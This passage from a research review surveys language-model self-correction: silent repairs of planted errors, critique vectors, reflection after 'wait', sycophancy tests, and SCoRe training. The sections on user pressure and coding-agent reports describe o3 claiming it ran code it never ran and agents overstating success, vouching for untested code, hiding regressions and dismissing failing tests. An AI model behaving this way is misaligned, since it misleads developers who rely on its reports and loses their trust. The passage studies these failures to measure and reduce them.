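In another kind of experiment, the signal appears before the model openly corrects itself. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes models that drift off topic under steering and then sometimes return to the question. Across 146 such recoveries, internal features linked to self-correction were 4.4 times as active during the off-topic text as in ordinary answers. The ordinary answers never went off topic, so the higher activity may reflect the drift rather than an upcoming correction.

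### Right answers after a wrong trace

In reasoning models, a mistake in the trace need not reach the final answer. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (Phan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens between the mistake and the answer. For each problem, GPT-5 wrote the start of a reasoning trace and stopped right after an arithmetic mistake. The model being tested then continued the trace and gave its answer. The study tested Qwen3-4B and three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained on its output), with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters.

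In one problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. The planted opening contains the error 3 + 4 = 6, and R1-32B concluded in its trace that she makes $20. Its final answer correctly gave 3 + 4 = 7 and a total of $18, but didn't mention the trace's $20 figure.

On GSM8K problems, the three R1 models made this kind of silent repair in 55% to 77% of cases and corrected the error openly in the trace in under 6%. On harder competition problems, they repaired the error silently in 41% to 58% of cases. Qwen3-4B, by contrast, backtracked openly in 42.7% of the GSM8K cases and 81.9% of the harder ones, and repaired the error silently in 20.1% and 10.8%, respectively.

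The pattern nearly disappears when the models make their own mistakes. In GSM8K problems without a planted error, the models followed a wrong trace with a right answer at most 1.9% of the time. That share is low partly because most traces were right, but even when the trace was wrong, the models recovered in only 5% to 11% of cases. Planted errors appear in problems that the model can usually solve, whereas its own errors tend to occur in problems that it finds hard.

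Phan and colleagues call the silent repairs a "hidden critique ability", in which the model detects the error internally without saying so. They tested other explanations by changing the set-up. Each column below gives the percentage of GSM8K cases in which the trace was wrong but the answer was right.

| Model | Original test | Newly written problems | Trace closed right after the error | Question hidden | Answer must begin "Based on my thinking above" |
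|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 20.1 | 48.7 | 80.5 | 12.1 | 12.2 |
| R1-8B | 55.1 | 68.5 | 67.3 | 41.4 | 31.6 |
| R1-14B | 77.4 | 71.2 | 77.6 | 62.0 | 55.3 |
| R1-32B | 74.0 | 71.6 | 80.1 | 66.8 | 62.6 |

The new problems rule out memorised answers. The changes in the last two columns test whether the models ignored the trace and solved the problem again from the question. Both lowered the repair rate for every model, so solving the problem again probably explains some of the repairs, but most of them remained in the two larger R1 models.

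Recalculation remains a simpler explanation than hidden detection. When the question is hidden, the trace still shows that Janet eats three eggs and bakes with four. If the final answer restates the sum, the model will most likely complete "3 + 4 =" with 7, correcting the error whether or not it detected the wrong total of 6 in the trace.

### The critique vector

Phan and colleagues looked for the hidden ability by comparing activations in two groups of runs on the same 1,000 problems. In one group, the model had recovered from a planted error, and in the other, its trace was correct throughout. The average difference between the groups, taken over the tokens of the final answer, gave them a "critique vector". The vocabulary items that this vector most promotes included "wrongly", "Nope" and "Actually" for Qwen3-4B, and "Wait" and "however" for R1-32B.

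Steering with the vector changed how often the models recovered from errors. With planted GSM8K errors, adding the vector raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 77% to nearly 90%, and subtracting it lowered accuracy to just over 50%. Steering also made the models about 5 percentage points better at finding the faulty step in other people's solutions. Steering with the model's own representation of the word "wrong" had no consistent effect, so the vector represents more than a general association with error.

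It is harder to say whether the vector contains a detection signal. The vector comes from comparing wrong traces with right ones, so part of it could reflect a faulty trace in the input. Phan and colleagues tested this by applying a probe trained on the same contrast to runs in which the model had failed to recover. The probe classed 64% to 68% of these runs as recoveries. The researchers read this as close to chance, but a probe that responded only to recovery should have classed almost none of them as recoveries.

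A new probe, trained only on runs with a planted error, did better, separating recoveries from failures on GSM8K with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.99. However, it also read activations averaged over the final answer, and by then the model had already written the right or wrong sum. A probe at the end of the trace could show whether a sign of the error appears before the answer begins.

The gains on ordinary benchmarks are also hard to interpret. Adding the vector raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on unaltered GSM8K problems from 57.7% to 62.9%, but elsewhere in the paper the same model solves about 96% of them without steering. Phan and colleagues scored whether the answers were right, so their steering results don't show whether a more "critical" model is more likely to admit a mistake.

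### A false belief or a suppressed correction

Yang and Jia argue that a model stays silent about its error because its activations represent the wrong answer as correct at the moment when it would have to object. The competing explanation is that the model could correct the error but seldom does so when the error is in its own turn. Tsui found that steering along a direction for conversational role increased correction, which supports this second explanation. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) also supports it, reporting that models flag a false claim more readily when the same claim is labelled as another speaker's. The paper calls the failure "a chat-template artifact" and attributes the difference to instruction tuning, which gives models much more practice in responding to users and tools than in disputing their own reasoning. When told to audit that reasoning, a model tends to recompute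 the result without identifying the false step.

The two accounts may apply to different kinds of mistakes. Tsui's planted errors were often blatant, such as 1 + 1 = 3, and a model can easily reject them in a user's message. Yang and Jia studied plausible but wrong names that the model had produced itself. Relabelling helped much less with real errors, of which Tsui's models corrected at most 11%. In Yang and Jia's experiments, steering towards disbelief produced retractions without any change of label, so a model can retract a mistake in its own turn. False belief is the better-supported explanation for a model's own plausible mistakes.

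A direct test would put the same wrong answer first in the model's turn and then in the user's message, and read the belief probe in both places:

- If belief is lower in the user's message, and the model corrects more of the answers whose scores fell most, the label probably works by changing belief.
- If belief stays the same but corrections increase, the label has an effect of its own.
- If belief is already low in the model's own turn and the model still says nothing, something other than false belief is holding the correction back.

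The test would also need to include correct answers, because a label that makes a model dispute everything would increase corrections too. Researchers could then steer along the belief direction while holding the role direction fixed, and vice versa, to show whether either has an effect without the other.

Even this test would depend on what the probe measures, because a belief probe returns a score whether or not the model has evaluated its answer. When the model finishes writing "Hillary Clinton", it may not yet have retrieved her birthplace, Chicago. A high score might instead reflect how well her name fits the question, since she represented New York in the Senate. In that case, "not yet checked" would describe the answer better than "falsely believed", and would explain why the extra "is" more than doubled Llama's recall on Wikidata.

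A probe's results also depend on the labels used to train it. In *Deep Hidden Cognition Facilitates Reliable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Chen, Hu and Hong (2025) found attention heads that let a probe judge whether reasoning steps were correct with up to 85% accuracy. But GPT-4o had written the wrong steps, while the right ones came from the datasets' own solutions, so the probe may have learned partly to recognise GPT-4o's style. Llama's activations can seem to show either that it knew its answer was wrong or that it didn't, depending on which of Yang and Jia's two probes is used. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) adds that a state found with a probe doesn't necessarily predict behaviour.

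Steering gives stronger evidence than a probe alone because it tests whether a direction affects what the model does. It still needs a comparison with random directions. Yang and Jia compared their steering direction with its opposite, which had the opposite effect, and with two directions built from their own questions. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) used random directions in a related setting, where a user challenges the model's answer. In Qwen3-4B, the learned direction reduced wrongful changes of mind only by reducing justified ones as well. In OLMo 2 7B, it did no better than a random direction of the same size.

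## Observation of reasoning traces and working agents

In most of the experiments so far, researchers chose the questions and often wrote the mistakes themselves. In observational studies, they let models work normally, then search the record for mistakes and check what the models did about them. The record may be a reasoning trace, a conversation or the log of an agent working on someone's code.

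### What follows "Wait"

Reasoning models often keep going after they have reached an answer. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, measured what this extra reasoning achieves. They collected 3,427 solutions from each of eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems. A language model marked each point where a trace reached a possible answer, and a rule-based program checked whether that answer was right. People who reviewed 426 of these marks judged 94% of them correct. Kang and colleagues call the text between one answer and the next a "reflection".

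More than 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged. Usually, fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The rest replaced one wrong answer with another or a right answer with a wrong one. Reflections took up between 16.8% and 47.8% of the tokens, depending on the model, and raised accuracy by between 1.4 and 3.5 percentage points.

The 2% understates how well the models correct themselves, because many reflections follow an answer that is already right. Suppose a model's first answer is right 70% of the time and its last answer 73% of the time. Its reflections have then corrected a net 3 of every 30 wrong first answers, or 10%. The 90% also combines successful checks, where the model confirms a right answer, with a form of doubling down, where it repeats a wrong one.

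The method misses any correction that comes before the first answer. If a model writes 3 + 4 = 6 and corrects it before reaching a total, the method counts one answer and no reflection. So the study shows that models rarely change an answer once they have one, but not that they rarely correct themselves. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones, where they were more likely to be wrong.

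The word "wait" is an unreliable sign that a model is about to change its mind. *Oops, Wait* (2026) sorts uses of the word by whether they come before or after the point where the probability of the model's answer jumps. Before the jump, "wait" tends to question or extend the reasoning, as in "Wait, but in this case". After it, the model usually uses the word to double-check or restate a settled answer. Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, found features in a model's activations that make "wait" more or less likely. Changing these features produced different behaviours, such as starting again from the beginning, recalling a fact or expressing doubt.

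How often a model writes "wait" depends heavily on its training data. Tsui found few correction markers in ordinary fine-tuning data. In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested 120 versions of open models to trace the use of "wait" through training. The table shows four cases, with accuracy measured on the MATH-500 competition problems.

| Model | Training step | Accuracy before | After | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens before | After |
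|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | Outcome-only reinforcement learning | 10.8% | 91.4% | 0 | under 0.01 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Fine-tuning on reasoning traces | 35.8% | 89.5% | under 0.01 | 3.25 |
| OLMo-3 7B | Mid-training, after the main pretraining | 0.1% | 35.7% | 0.04 | 4.03 |
| OLMo-3 7B RL-Zero | Outcome-only reinforcement learning | 52.3% | 84.9% | 5.07 | 12.68 |

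Kou and colleagues examined 18 models that had not picked up the word "wait" before reinforcement learning. Their accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 points during that training, but 17 of them still wrote "wait" fewer than 0.05 times per 1,000 tokens. By contrast, 13 of 14 models trained on reasoning traces picked up the word. When a model already used it, reinforcement learning sometimes multiplied its frequency, as in OLMo-3, and sometimes didn't. These comparisons show the stage of training at which the word appeared, but not which training examples it came from. They also show that a model can become much better at mathematics without writing "wait", and that a rising count may reflect the training recipe as much as better checking.

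To find out what the word signals, Kou and colleagues gave each model a run of correct steps and a copy of the same steps with one arithmetic mistake. They then recorded whether "wait", "hmm" or a similar marker appeared within two sentences. From the hit rate (markers after a mistake) and the false-alarm rate (markers after correct steps), they computed

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)],

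where z converts a rate into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. A high d′ means that the marker separates mistakes from correct steps well, and a low c means that it appears readily in both cases. For example, a hit rate of 60% with 20% false alarms gives d′ = 1.09 and c = 0.29. Rates of 80% and 40% give the same d′ but c = −0.29. The second model catches more mistakes, but it also interrupts twice as much correct work and is no better at telling the two apart. In OLMo-3, reinforcement learning raised d′ and lowered c, so the marker became more informative and also more trigger-happy.

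Kou and colleagues also warn against using a language model to judge whether a trace contains a real revision, since its judgments can show the opposite trend from human labels. Jia and Mu had a similar problem with their judge's count of silent repairs. The problem affects Kang and colleagues' figures less, because they measure whether the answer changed, not whether the model seemed to reconsider.

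*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examines 24 reasoning traces that contained an error but ended in a right answer. A reader could not have spotted the error from the final answer in any of them. In eight, the model made the error while exploring an idea or explicitly repaired it before concluding. In seven, the error concerned a side claim, and in another seven it was a slip in calculation that didn't affect the conclusion. In the last two, the argument for the answer failed and the model was right by luck. The sample is small, and annotators disagreed most often over exploratory reasoning, but the absence of these errors from the final answers resembles the silent repairs that Phan and colleagues found after planted errors.

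### Pressure from users

In April 2025, the research lab Transluce published a study of a pre-release version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The model claimed to have taken actions it had not taken, such as running code, and defended those claims when users challenged it. OpenAI has since replaced o3 several times, so the study is a well-known early case and does not describe current models.

Chat software often removes a reasoning trace from the input once the model has replied. If the model later has to explain how it reached an answer, it may have no record to consult, so its explanation is a guess. This could account for some wrong explanations, but it doesn't excuse a model for insisting that it ran code when it could have said that it didn't know.

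*Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (Parikh, 2026) compares how older and newer models respond to pressure. In one four-turn scene, a user insists that 5 × 9 = 54 and becomes contemptuous. In another, the user begs for a backdated doctor's note. The oldest third of the 38 models gave in 43% of the time, compared with 23% for models released since mid-2025.

A separate test used 20 choices with no clearly right answer, such as whether to name a cat Luna or Willow. Parikh compared a neutral question with a statement that ended in "right?", as in "Luna is the better choice, right?" Earlier GPT models agreed with the statement 4 points more often than with the question, and the latest ones agreed 28 points less often. Claude models went from agreeing 7 points more often to 32 points less often. But when he replaced "right?" with "maybe?", all 45 models agreed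 more often than with the neutral question, by an average of 19.6 points. Since neither option was clearly better, the models were reacting to how sure the user sounded.

Newer models evidently give way less under pressure, but these tests can't show whether they are better at admitting mistakes. The model is right in the arithmetic scene, so a model that never gave way would do perfectly there, and it would also defend its own false claims, as o3 did. A fair test would also include scenes in which the user is right and the model is wrong, and would compare how often the model gives way in each kind of scene.

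### Agents that build on their own code

A coding agent's mistakes stay in the files it has edited, and its later work may depend on them. In *FEATUREARC*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave ten agents 73 tasks, each of which follows one software feature through 2 to 10 stages taken from the histories of real projects. In one task, the agent first adds a command that starts a run, then adds a second command that calls the first and waits for it to finish, and later lets users supply files.

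After each stage, hidden tests checked the new behaviour and whatever had worked before. The agent never saw the results and went straight on to the next request in the same session, using its own code whether or not it worked. Because nobody told the agent that anything was wrong, the sequence tested unprompted self-correction.

The agents passed the first stage 62.7% of the time, but only 28.5% of the finished features worked. Agents got the new behaviour right in the next stage 70.2% of the time after passing a stage, and 22.6% of the time after failing one. Harder tasks could explain some of this gap, but it remained when Wang, Wu and colleagues compared agents on the same stage of the same task (72.6% against 29.0%). The remaining gap could still arise because weaker agents are more likely to fail both stages. But the logs also suggest that the earlier mistakes themselves contributed,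 since defects left over from an earlier stage caused 47.1% of later failures entirely and another 25.9% in part.

In 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure, the agent never noticed the earlier error. The table shows results for eight of the agents and the average over all ten.

| Agent | First stage passed | Whole feature working | Earlier failure unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 83.6% | 49.3% | 95.2% |
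| GPT-6 Astra | 67.1% | 37.0% | 95.6% |
| Hunyuan 4 Preview | 60.3% | 34.2% | 90.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | 64.4% | 31.5% | 94.5% |
| Grok 4.7 | 60.3% | 26.0% | 99.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 61.6% | 23.3% | 97.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 56.2% | 19.2% | 98.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52.1% | 17.8% | 96.6% |
| All ten | 62.7% | 28.5% | 94.9% |

Agents noticed an earlier error in only 50 stages and repaired it in 34 of them. Of the 525 attempts that included a failed stage, 14 ended with a working feature. Claude Opus 5.5 made the fewest mistakes but was no more likely than average to notice them, perhaps partly because a stronger agent's remaining mistakes are harder to spot.

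Three language models read the logs and voted on whether the agent had noticed. One of the researchers labelled a sample without seeing their votes and agreed in 56 of 60 cases. Tencent, which made the benchmark, also makes Hunyuan 4 Preview, which was one of the three judges and has the lowest unnoticed rate in the table. Its lead of a few points therefore deserves some caution, but this doesn't affect the broader finding.

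Agents also wrote and ran tests of their own, and 73.8% of stages ended with those tests passing. Wang, Wu and colleagues call a passing result misleading if the stage then failed the hidden tests for the new behaviour. This happened in 28.7% of cases after a passed stage and 75.5% after a failed one. The rise looks like a sign that the agents' tests get much worse after a mistake, but the overall success rates suggest otherwise:

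| Previous stage | Success rate in all next stages | Success rate when the agent's own tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 70.2% | 71.3% |
| Failed | 22.6% | 24.5% |

In both situations, an observer could learn almost nothing from the fact that the agent's own tests had passed. The misleading results became more common after a failure because further failures became more common.

The tests were uninformative partly because an agent that misreads a requirement will write the same misreading into its test. Wang, Wu and colleagues examined 60 cases where the agent's tests covered every requirement and passed, but the hidden tests failed. All came from first stages or from stages that directly followed a passed one. The missed behaviour was stated explicitly in a specification the agent had received in 34 cases, followed from the specifications in 12, and followed from the existing code in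 14.

The agent also rarely corrected its work after one of its own tests failed. In 321 of the 367 stages that ended with a failing test, it dismissed the failure as unrelated or already present. Only 23 of those 321 dismissals followed a run of the same test on the starting code, which would have shown whether the fault was old. Some of the dismissals must have been right, because 45.2% of the 367 stages still passed the hidden tests. By Tencent's own count, Hunyuan 4 Preview dismissed the failure in 44 of 46 such stages and checked the starting code in 5 of the 44.

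### What agents report about their work

Developers who don't follow an agent step by step rely on the report it writes at the end. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, studied such reports in SWE-chat, a collection of real sessions between developers and coding agents. They began with claims that a user had disputed and the agent had then conceded were false or unsupported. Two of the researchers compared 339 of these claims with the record of what the agent had done. They sorted the claims into four categories, with a few in more than one.

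| Category | Claims | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 235 | 69.3% | The agent reported "Done" but had pushed the changes to the wrong branch |
| Misreported observations | 45 | 13.3% | The agent reported 14 pending to-do items when there were 10 |
| Faulty technical explanations | 42 | 12.4% | The agent stated a possible cause of silent audio as a fact |
| Evidence credited to the wrong thing | 28 | 8.3% | The agent reported a fix as "deployed and healthy" when the health check was for an older version |

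An agent can do real work and still make a false claim. The agent that reported "Done" had merged the changes and passed 225 tests, and only the last step was wrong. Invented actions like o3's were uncommon, as only 13 of the 339 claims misreported whether or when the agent had done something, or what an action had changed.

Yang, He and colleagues included only cases that ended in an admission, so this part of the study doesn't show how often agents concede when a user is right. In these cases, where the agent admitted the mistake only after a challenge, sorting out the problem took a median of three further messages from the user and 5.6 minutes of recorded agent time. The averages were higher, at 4.3 messages and 12.7 minutes.

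To measure how common such claims are, they drew a separate sample of 435 reports and checked the claims against the records. Of these reports, 162 (37.2%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 100 of those contained more than one. They counted claims that go further than the evidence supports as unfaithful, even if the claims might be true, but left out claims that the records couldn't settle. The developers in SWE-chat had chosen to log their sessions and worked on public code, so the rate may differ inside companies.

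They also built a detector by giving GPT-6 Astra the report, the log of the work and a set of checks based on the four categories. On 2,356 claims, it found 87.0% of the unfaithful ones, and 90.9% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. With only a request to find unfaithful claims instead of the checks, Astra found 59.7%, and 78.8% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. So the logs usually contained the evidence the agent needed to correct its report. This doesn't show that the agent could have used that evidence, because the detector had been told to look for errors.

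*AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) is a stricter test of final reports because it faults a report only when the record contradicts it. The coding agents in the study had to build or improve other agents, such as one that translates scientific papers. The researchers compared 61 final reports with the files the agents delivered, the actions in their logs and the feedback they had received. In 40 reports, the agent claimed to have completed the task, and the record contradicted 9 of these claims. In the other 21, the agent admitted that the work was partly or wholly unsuccessful, and the record contradicted none of these admissions.

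In four of the nine unsupported reports, the agent vouched for code it had never run in its final form. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, wrote that its final program produced the required output on both practice cases, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run. Other reports contradicted feedback the agent had already received. Qwen3.6 called its web-research agent complete and said that all its citations led to real sources, although one round earlier the evaluation had scored both practice cases 5 out of 100 and found no matching citations.

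None of the 21 admissions was contradicted, but this is weak evidence that agents rarely admit to failures that didn't happen. Nineteen came from tasks in which an agent had to build another agent from scratch, and the results averaged 11.2 out of 100 on new cases. When nearly every attempt falls short, an agent that admits partial failure will almost always be right. Measuring how often agents make false admissions would require tasks on which they often succeed. The sample is also small enough that, if 13% of admissions were false, a set of 21 would still contain no false ones about one time in twenty.

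The agents that these builders delivered also misreported their own work. In a group of tasks that involved adding features to existing products, 13 of 33 delivered agents claimed results that their own logs or files contradicted. One described a change as "applied exactly once" when the log showed the agent had never applied it. A published example for that task had included a warning that claiming an unachieved result would score worse than reporting it as unmet.

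Parikh also tested agents, at a cost of about two dollars per set-up. He gave 14 combinations of model and software a small code repository and a one-line instruction. Each repository contained a shortcut that would make the job look finished. He used six scenarios with three attempts each, and a script compared the agent's changes on disk with its messages to the user.

Agents rarely took the shortcut and reported the job as done. Codex and Gemini CLI, the command-line agents from OpenAI and Google, each did it twice in 12 attempts, and most others never did. A broader count covered misleading final messages that claimed tests had passed when none had been run, left out a destructive command, or said almost nothing after the agent had edited files. Gemini CLI gave such a message in 5 of 18 attempts and Claude Code in 2, while most set-ups never did.

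The set-ups differed more when a user insisted on something that the repository's documentation contradicted. Codex went along without mentioning the contradiction in all six of its replies, while Claude Code, Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3 never did. Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in three of six replies in Google's own software and in all six in another program, OpenCode, so the software around a model also affects how openly it behaves. These samples are very small. An agent that went along silently 39% of the time would have a 5% chance of never doing so in six replies.

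The rates in these studies range from zero to more than a third, largely because the studies count different things. Yang, He and colleagues checked individual claims from real sessions, including claims that were only overstated. Wang, Qian and colleagues required a contradiction, and Parikh looked for a short list of behaviours in small, clean repositories. An agent that wrote "Done" after pushing to the wrong branch would count as unfaithful in the first study but wouldn't match anything on Parikh's list.

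### Unnoticed, forgotten or concealed

An agent that doesn't mention a mistake may have missed it, or may have noticed it and kept quiet, and a log usually doesn't show which. In *FEATUREARC*, "never notices" means that the judges found no sign of noticing in what the agent wrote and did. An agent that detected a fault internally but gave no sign of it would get the same label. Other researchers have measured error signals in activations, and these needn't show up in the text either.

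Still, the agents in that study behaved as if they didn't know their code was broken. In the nine set-ups that ran in Claude Code, the typical number of actions was only 4% to 18% higher after a failed stage than after a passed one. Claude Opus 5.5 spent 15.0% of its actions on testing after a failure and 15.3% after a success. An agent hiding a fault it knew about might behave the same way, but it would have had little reason to hide it, since nobody had asked about the earlier stage and fixing the fault would have helped it pass the next one.

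In a few cases, the log does show that the agent had the information. While improving a productivity agent for *AgentSWE*, DeepSeek-V4-Flash noted that its second version had raised the average score but made four tasks much worse, one of them dropping from 97 to 0. Its final report left out all four. It also described two tasks as stuck at zero in every round, though its own notes listed one of them at 36 and later 22. The agent had noticed the losses, but it did three more rounds of work before writing the report. It could have lost track of them, or left them out because they weakened its account of the work.

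Other false reports have more innocent explanations. GPT-5.5 described improvements to a file, but the delivered version didn't include them. The evaluation software had automatically selected the version from the round with the best practice score, while the agent was referring to work it had really done in a later round.

Asking the agent directly whether its earlier work is correct would narrow the possibilities but not settle them. If the agent then names the fault, it may have known about it all along or found it only because the question prompted it to check.

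## Training a model to correct itself

Developers can train a model to correct itself by using text that contains corrections or by rewarding it for correcting itself. Both methods can work. Fine-tuning on reasoning traces shrank the blind spot that Tsui measured, and Yang and Jia's fine-tuned models took back most of their wrong answers. But most such training aims for correct final answers, and a model can learn to reach those without telling the reader about the wrong answers it wrote along the way.

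### Mistakes in the pretraining text

The pretraining experiments in *Physics of Language Models* used school-type math problems generated by a program, so the researchers knew exactly where each mistake was. A problem lists quantities that depend on one another, such as the number of backpacks in a school's film studio, and the model has to calculate each one after the ones it depends on. All arithmetic uses remainders after division by 23, which keeps it easy. The usual mistake is to start on a quantity too early, for example by writing "Define Central High's Film Studio as" before calculating a number it needs.

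The researchers put such false starts into the training solutions. Before each correct step, the program inserted, with a fixed probability, the opening words of a step that wasn't possible yet, followed by a special marker meaning "go back". At a probability of 0.5, the text contained on average one false start per step. The researchers trained the models from scratch on this text, using ordinary next-token prediction.

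Every model got the same number of training tokens, so a model that saw more false starts saw fewer problems. Some models trained with the false starts masked, so they read the false starts but didn't learn to predict them. The table gives average accuracy over all the test sets, which included problems longer than any in training.

| Probability of a false start | Average accuracy | With false starts masked |
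|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91.8% | |
| 0.05 | 93.3% | 93.1% |
| 0.1 | 94.9% | 94.8% |
| 0.2 | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| 0.5 | 97.5% | 97.7% |

Masking made almost no difference, and the models didn't learn to make mistakes. For example, if a step has two possible right openings and eight possible wrong ones, and half the training examples go wrong, each right opening has a probability of 25% and each wrong one about 6%. A model that picks the most probable text therefore still starts correctly. Models trained with an error probability of 0.2 went back fewer than 0.3 times per problem on average, even on long problems. At 0.5, they went back between 2 and 4 times, though masking reduced this.

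Detecting a mistake turned out to be much easier than correcting it. A probe judged with 99% accuracy whether a quantity was ready to compute, but when a model trained only on error-free solutions retried the steps the probe flagged, it gained only about two points on the hardest problems. With a perfect detector, the model gained far more. The 99% covers all quantities, and the probe flagged only about 60% of the model's actual first mistakes, which may explain the difference.

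Trying again also relies on luck, because the model draws from the same predictions. An earlier part of *Physics of Language Models* traced many mistakes to wrong internal judgements about which quantities were ready to be computed, rather than to unlucky token choices. Sampling again is likely to repeat these mistakes.

The researchers then tested whether fine-tuning could teach self-correction to the model pretrained on error-free solutions. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of extra weights and leaves the original ones frozen. With false starts at a probability of 0.2, average accuracy was between 85.2% and 92.9%, depending on the number of extra weights and on masking. The model had scored 91.8% before fine-tuning, and pretraining on the same kind of text gave 96.2%. Fine-tuning all the weights reached 96.9%, but it took as many tokens as the original pretraining, and pretraining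 on twice as much text with false starts worked about as well.

They concluded that developers should put corrections into the pretraining text rather than leave them for fine-tuning. Tsui changed Llama's behaviour with only 5,306 reasoning traces, but Llama had been pretrained on human writing, which contains at least some corrections, whereas the models they fine-tuned had been pretrained on text without any. Tsui also measured recovery from planted errors, not accuracy on ordinary problems. So a small amount of fine-tuning may strengthen a model's existing ability to correct itself without being enough to create that ability.

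Real solutions don't come with mistakes already written in, so the researchers also tried a crude substitute that requires no understanding of the problem. They used the opening of a later step in the same solution as the false start. Average accuracy reached 95.5% when the probability of a false start was 0.1 but fell to 74.6% at 0.5, far below that of the model that never saw a mistake. Some of these "mistakes" were valid, because a later step is sometimes already possible. Accuracy probably fell partly because the model learned to back away from correct steps.

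These models correct themselves unprompted, marking the correction without explaining it. In the training text, the marker always comes right after the false start, before the model has computed anything from it, so the gains don't show that a model could recover from a mistake it had already used in later steps.

### Two attempts at one problem

Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, gave Google's Gemini models two attempts at each problem. Between the attempts, they told the model that there "might be an error in the solution above" and asked it to correct any error, without saying whether the first attempt was right.

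Kumar and colleagues began with supervised fine-tuning on the model's own attempts. STaR kept only the conversations in which a wrong first answer became right. Pair-SFT paired a wrong answer with a right answer to the same problem, as if the second had corrected the first. The table gives the results for Gemini 1.5 Flash on 500 competition problems, along with those for SCoRe, the method they developed in response. The last two columns are shares of all problems.

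| Training | First attempt right | Second attempt right | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| STaR | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| STaR, plus pairs of right answers | 53.6% | 54.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| Pair-SFT, plus pairs of right answers | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

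In the STaR examples, the first answer was always wrong, so the model didn't learn when to keep an answer, and it changed more right answers to wrong ones than before. Adding pairs in which both answers were right taught it to keep its answers, but it then corrected fewer wrong ones. With Pair-SFT, adding these pairs made the model stop correcting wrong answers and stop changing right answers to wrong ones.

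Pair-SFT also had a problem that Kumar and colleagues call distribution shift. As training went on, the model corrected more of a fixed set of wrong answers from its original version, but fewer of its own current answers. Wu and colleagues found a similar mismatch when they trained models on artificial errors.

Reinforcement learning avoids the mismatch, because the model practises on its own current answers. Kumar and colleagues therefore rewarded the model for a right second attempt. Both attempts got better, but the gap between them didn't grow, because the model had stopped revising. Two strategies earn the same reward on the training problems. The model can repair its first answer, or it can give the best first answer it can and repeat it. The figures for the untrained model suggest why training slides towards repetition:

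1. At the start, revising usually costs reward. The untrained model spoiled more than three times as many answers as it repaired, so leaving an answer alone pays better on average.
2. Training therefore makes the model less likely to change its answer.
3. Once changes are rare, training seldom produces a successful revision, and it can't reinforce what doesn't occur.
4. The reward can still rise, because the same weights produce both attempts. A better first answer, repeated, is also a better second answer.

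SCoRe counters this in two stages. In Stage I, only the second attempt earns a reward, and the model pays a penalty if its first attempts drift away from those of the untrained model:

r₂ − β × D,

where r₂ is 1 for a right second attempt and 0 for a wrong one, β sets the strength of the penalty, and D (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the probabilities behind the first attempt have moved. With the first attempt held in place, the model can gain only by revising well.

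Stage II rewards both attempts and adds a bonus to the second:

r₁ + r₂ + α(r₂ − r₁),

with α preferably above 1. A weaker penalty for drifting applies to both attempts. The table shows the reward for each outcome without the bonus and with α set to 2 as an example.

| First attempt | Second attempt | Without the bonus | With the bonus, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | 1 | 3 |
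| Right | Wrong | 1 | −1 |
| Right | Right | 2 | 2 |

Without the bonus, the model gets the same total reward for changing a right answer to a wrong one as for correcting a wrong one. The bonus increases the reward for corrections and penalizes changing a right answer to a wrong one. It also makes the total reward higher for a wrong answer followed by a right one than for two right answers, which could in principle encourage the model to make deliberate mistakes on its first attempt. That didn't happen here, since first-attempt accuracy rose from 52.6% to 60.0%.

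After SCoRe, the model repaired 29 of the 500 answers on its second attempt and spoiled 7, a net gain of 4.4 points. The paper's headline figure of 15.6% is the change in the difference between the two attempts, which went from −11.2 to +4.4 points. Spoiling fewer right answers accounts for 14.4 points of that change and repairing more wrong ones for only 1.2, so on these problems the model mainly learned when not to revise. On HumanEval, a programming benchmark, the gain came mostly from repairs. After training, Gemini 1.0 Pro scored 52.4% on its first attempt and 64.6% on its second, and it repaired 15.2% of all answers, up from 7.9% before training.

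Leaving out Stage I cut the net gain on the competition problems from 4.4 points to 2.2, and leaving out the bonus cut it to 2.6. Both parts seem to help, though the larger drop is only 11 problems.

SCoRe trains prompted self-correction, because the second attempt always follows an instruction. It doesn't require the model to admit a mistake. In one published example, the model must find the remainder when (n+2)(n+4)(n+6) is divided by 7, given that n leaves a remainder of 2. Its first answer is 1 and its second is 3, which is correct. The second attempt never mentions the earlier answer, and the reward would have been the same if it had.

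### Alternating answers and checks

*Boosting LLM Reasoning via Spontaneous Self-Correction* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduces SPOC, a method developed at Meta that needs no instruction between attempts. The model writes an answer, then a short reflection that ends in "Yes" if it judges the answer correct and "No" if it doesn't. After a "No" it tries again in the same response, and after a "Yes" it stops.

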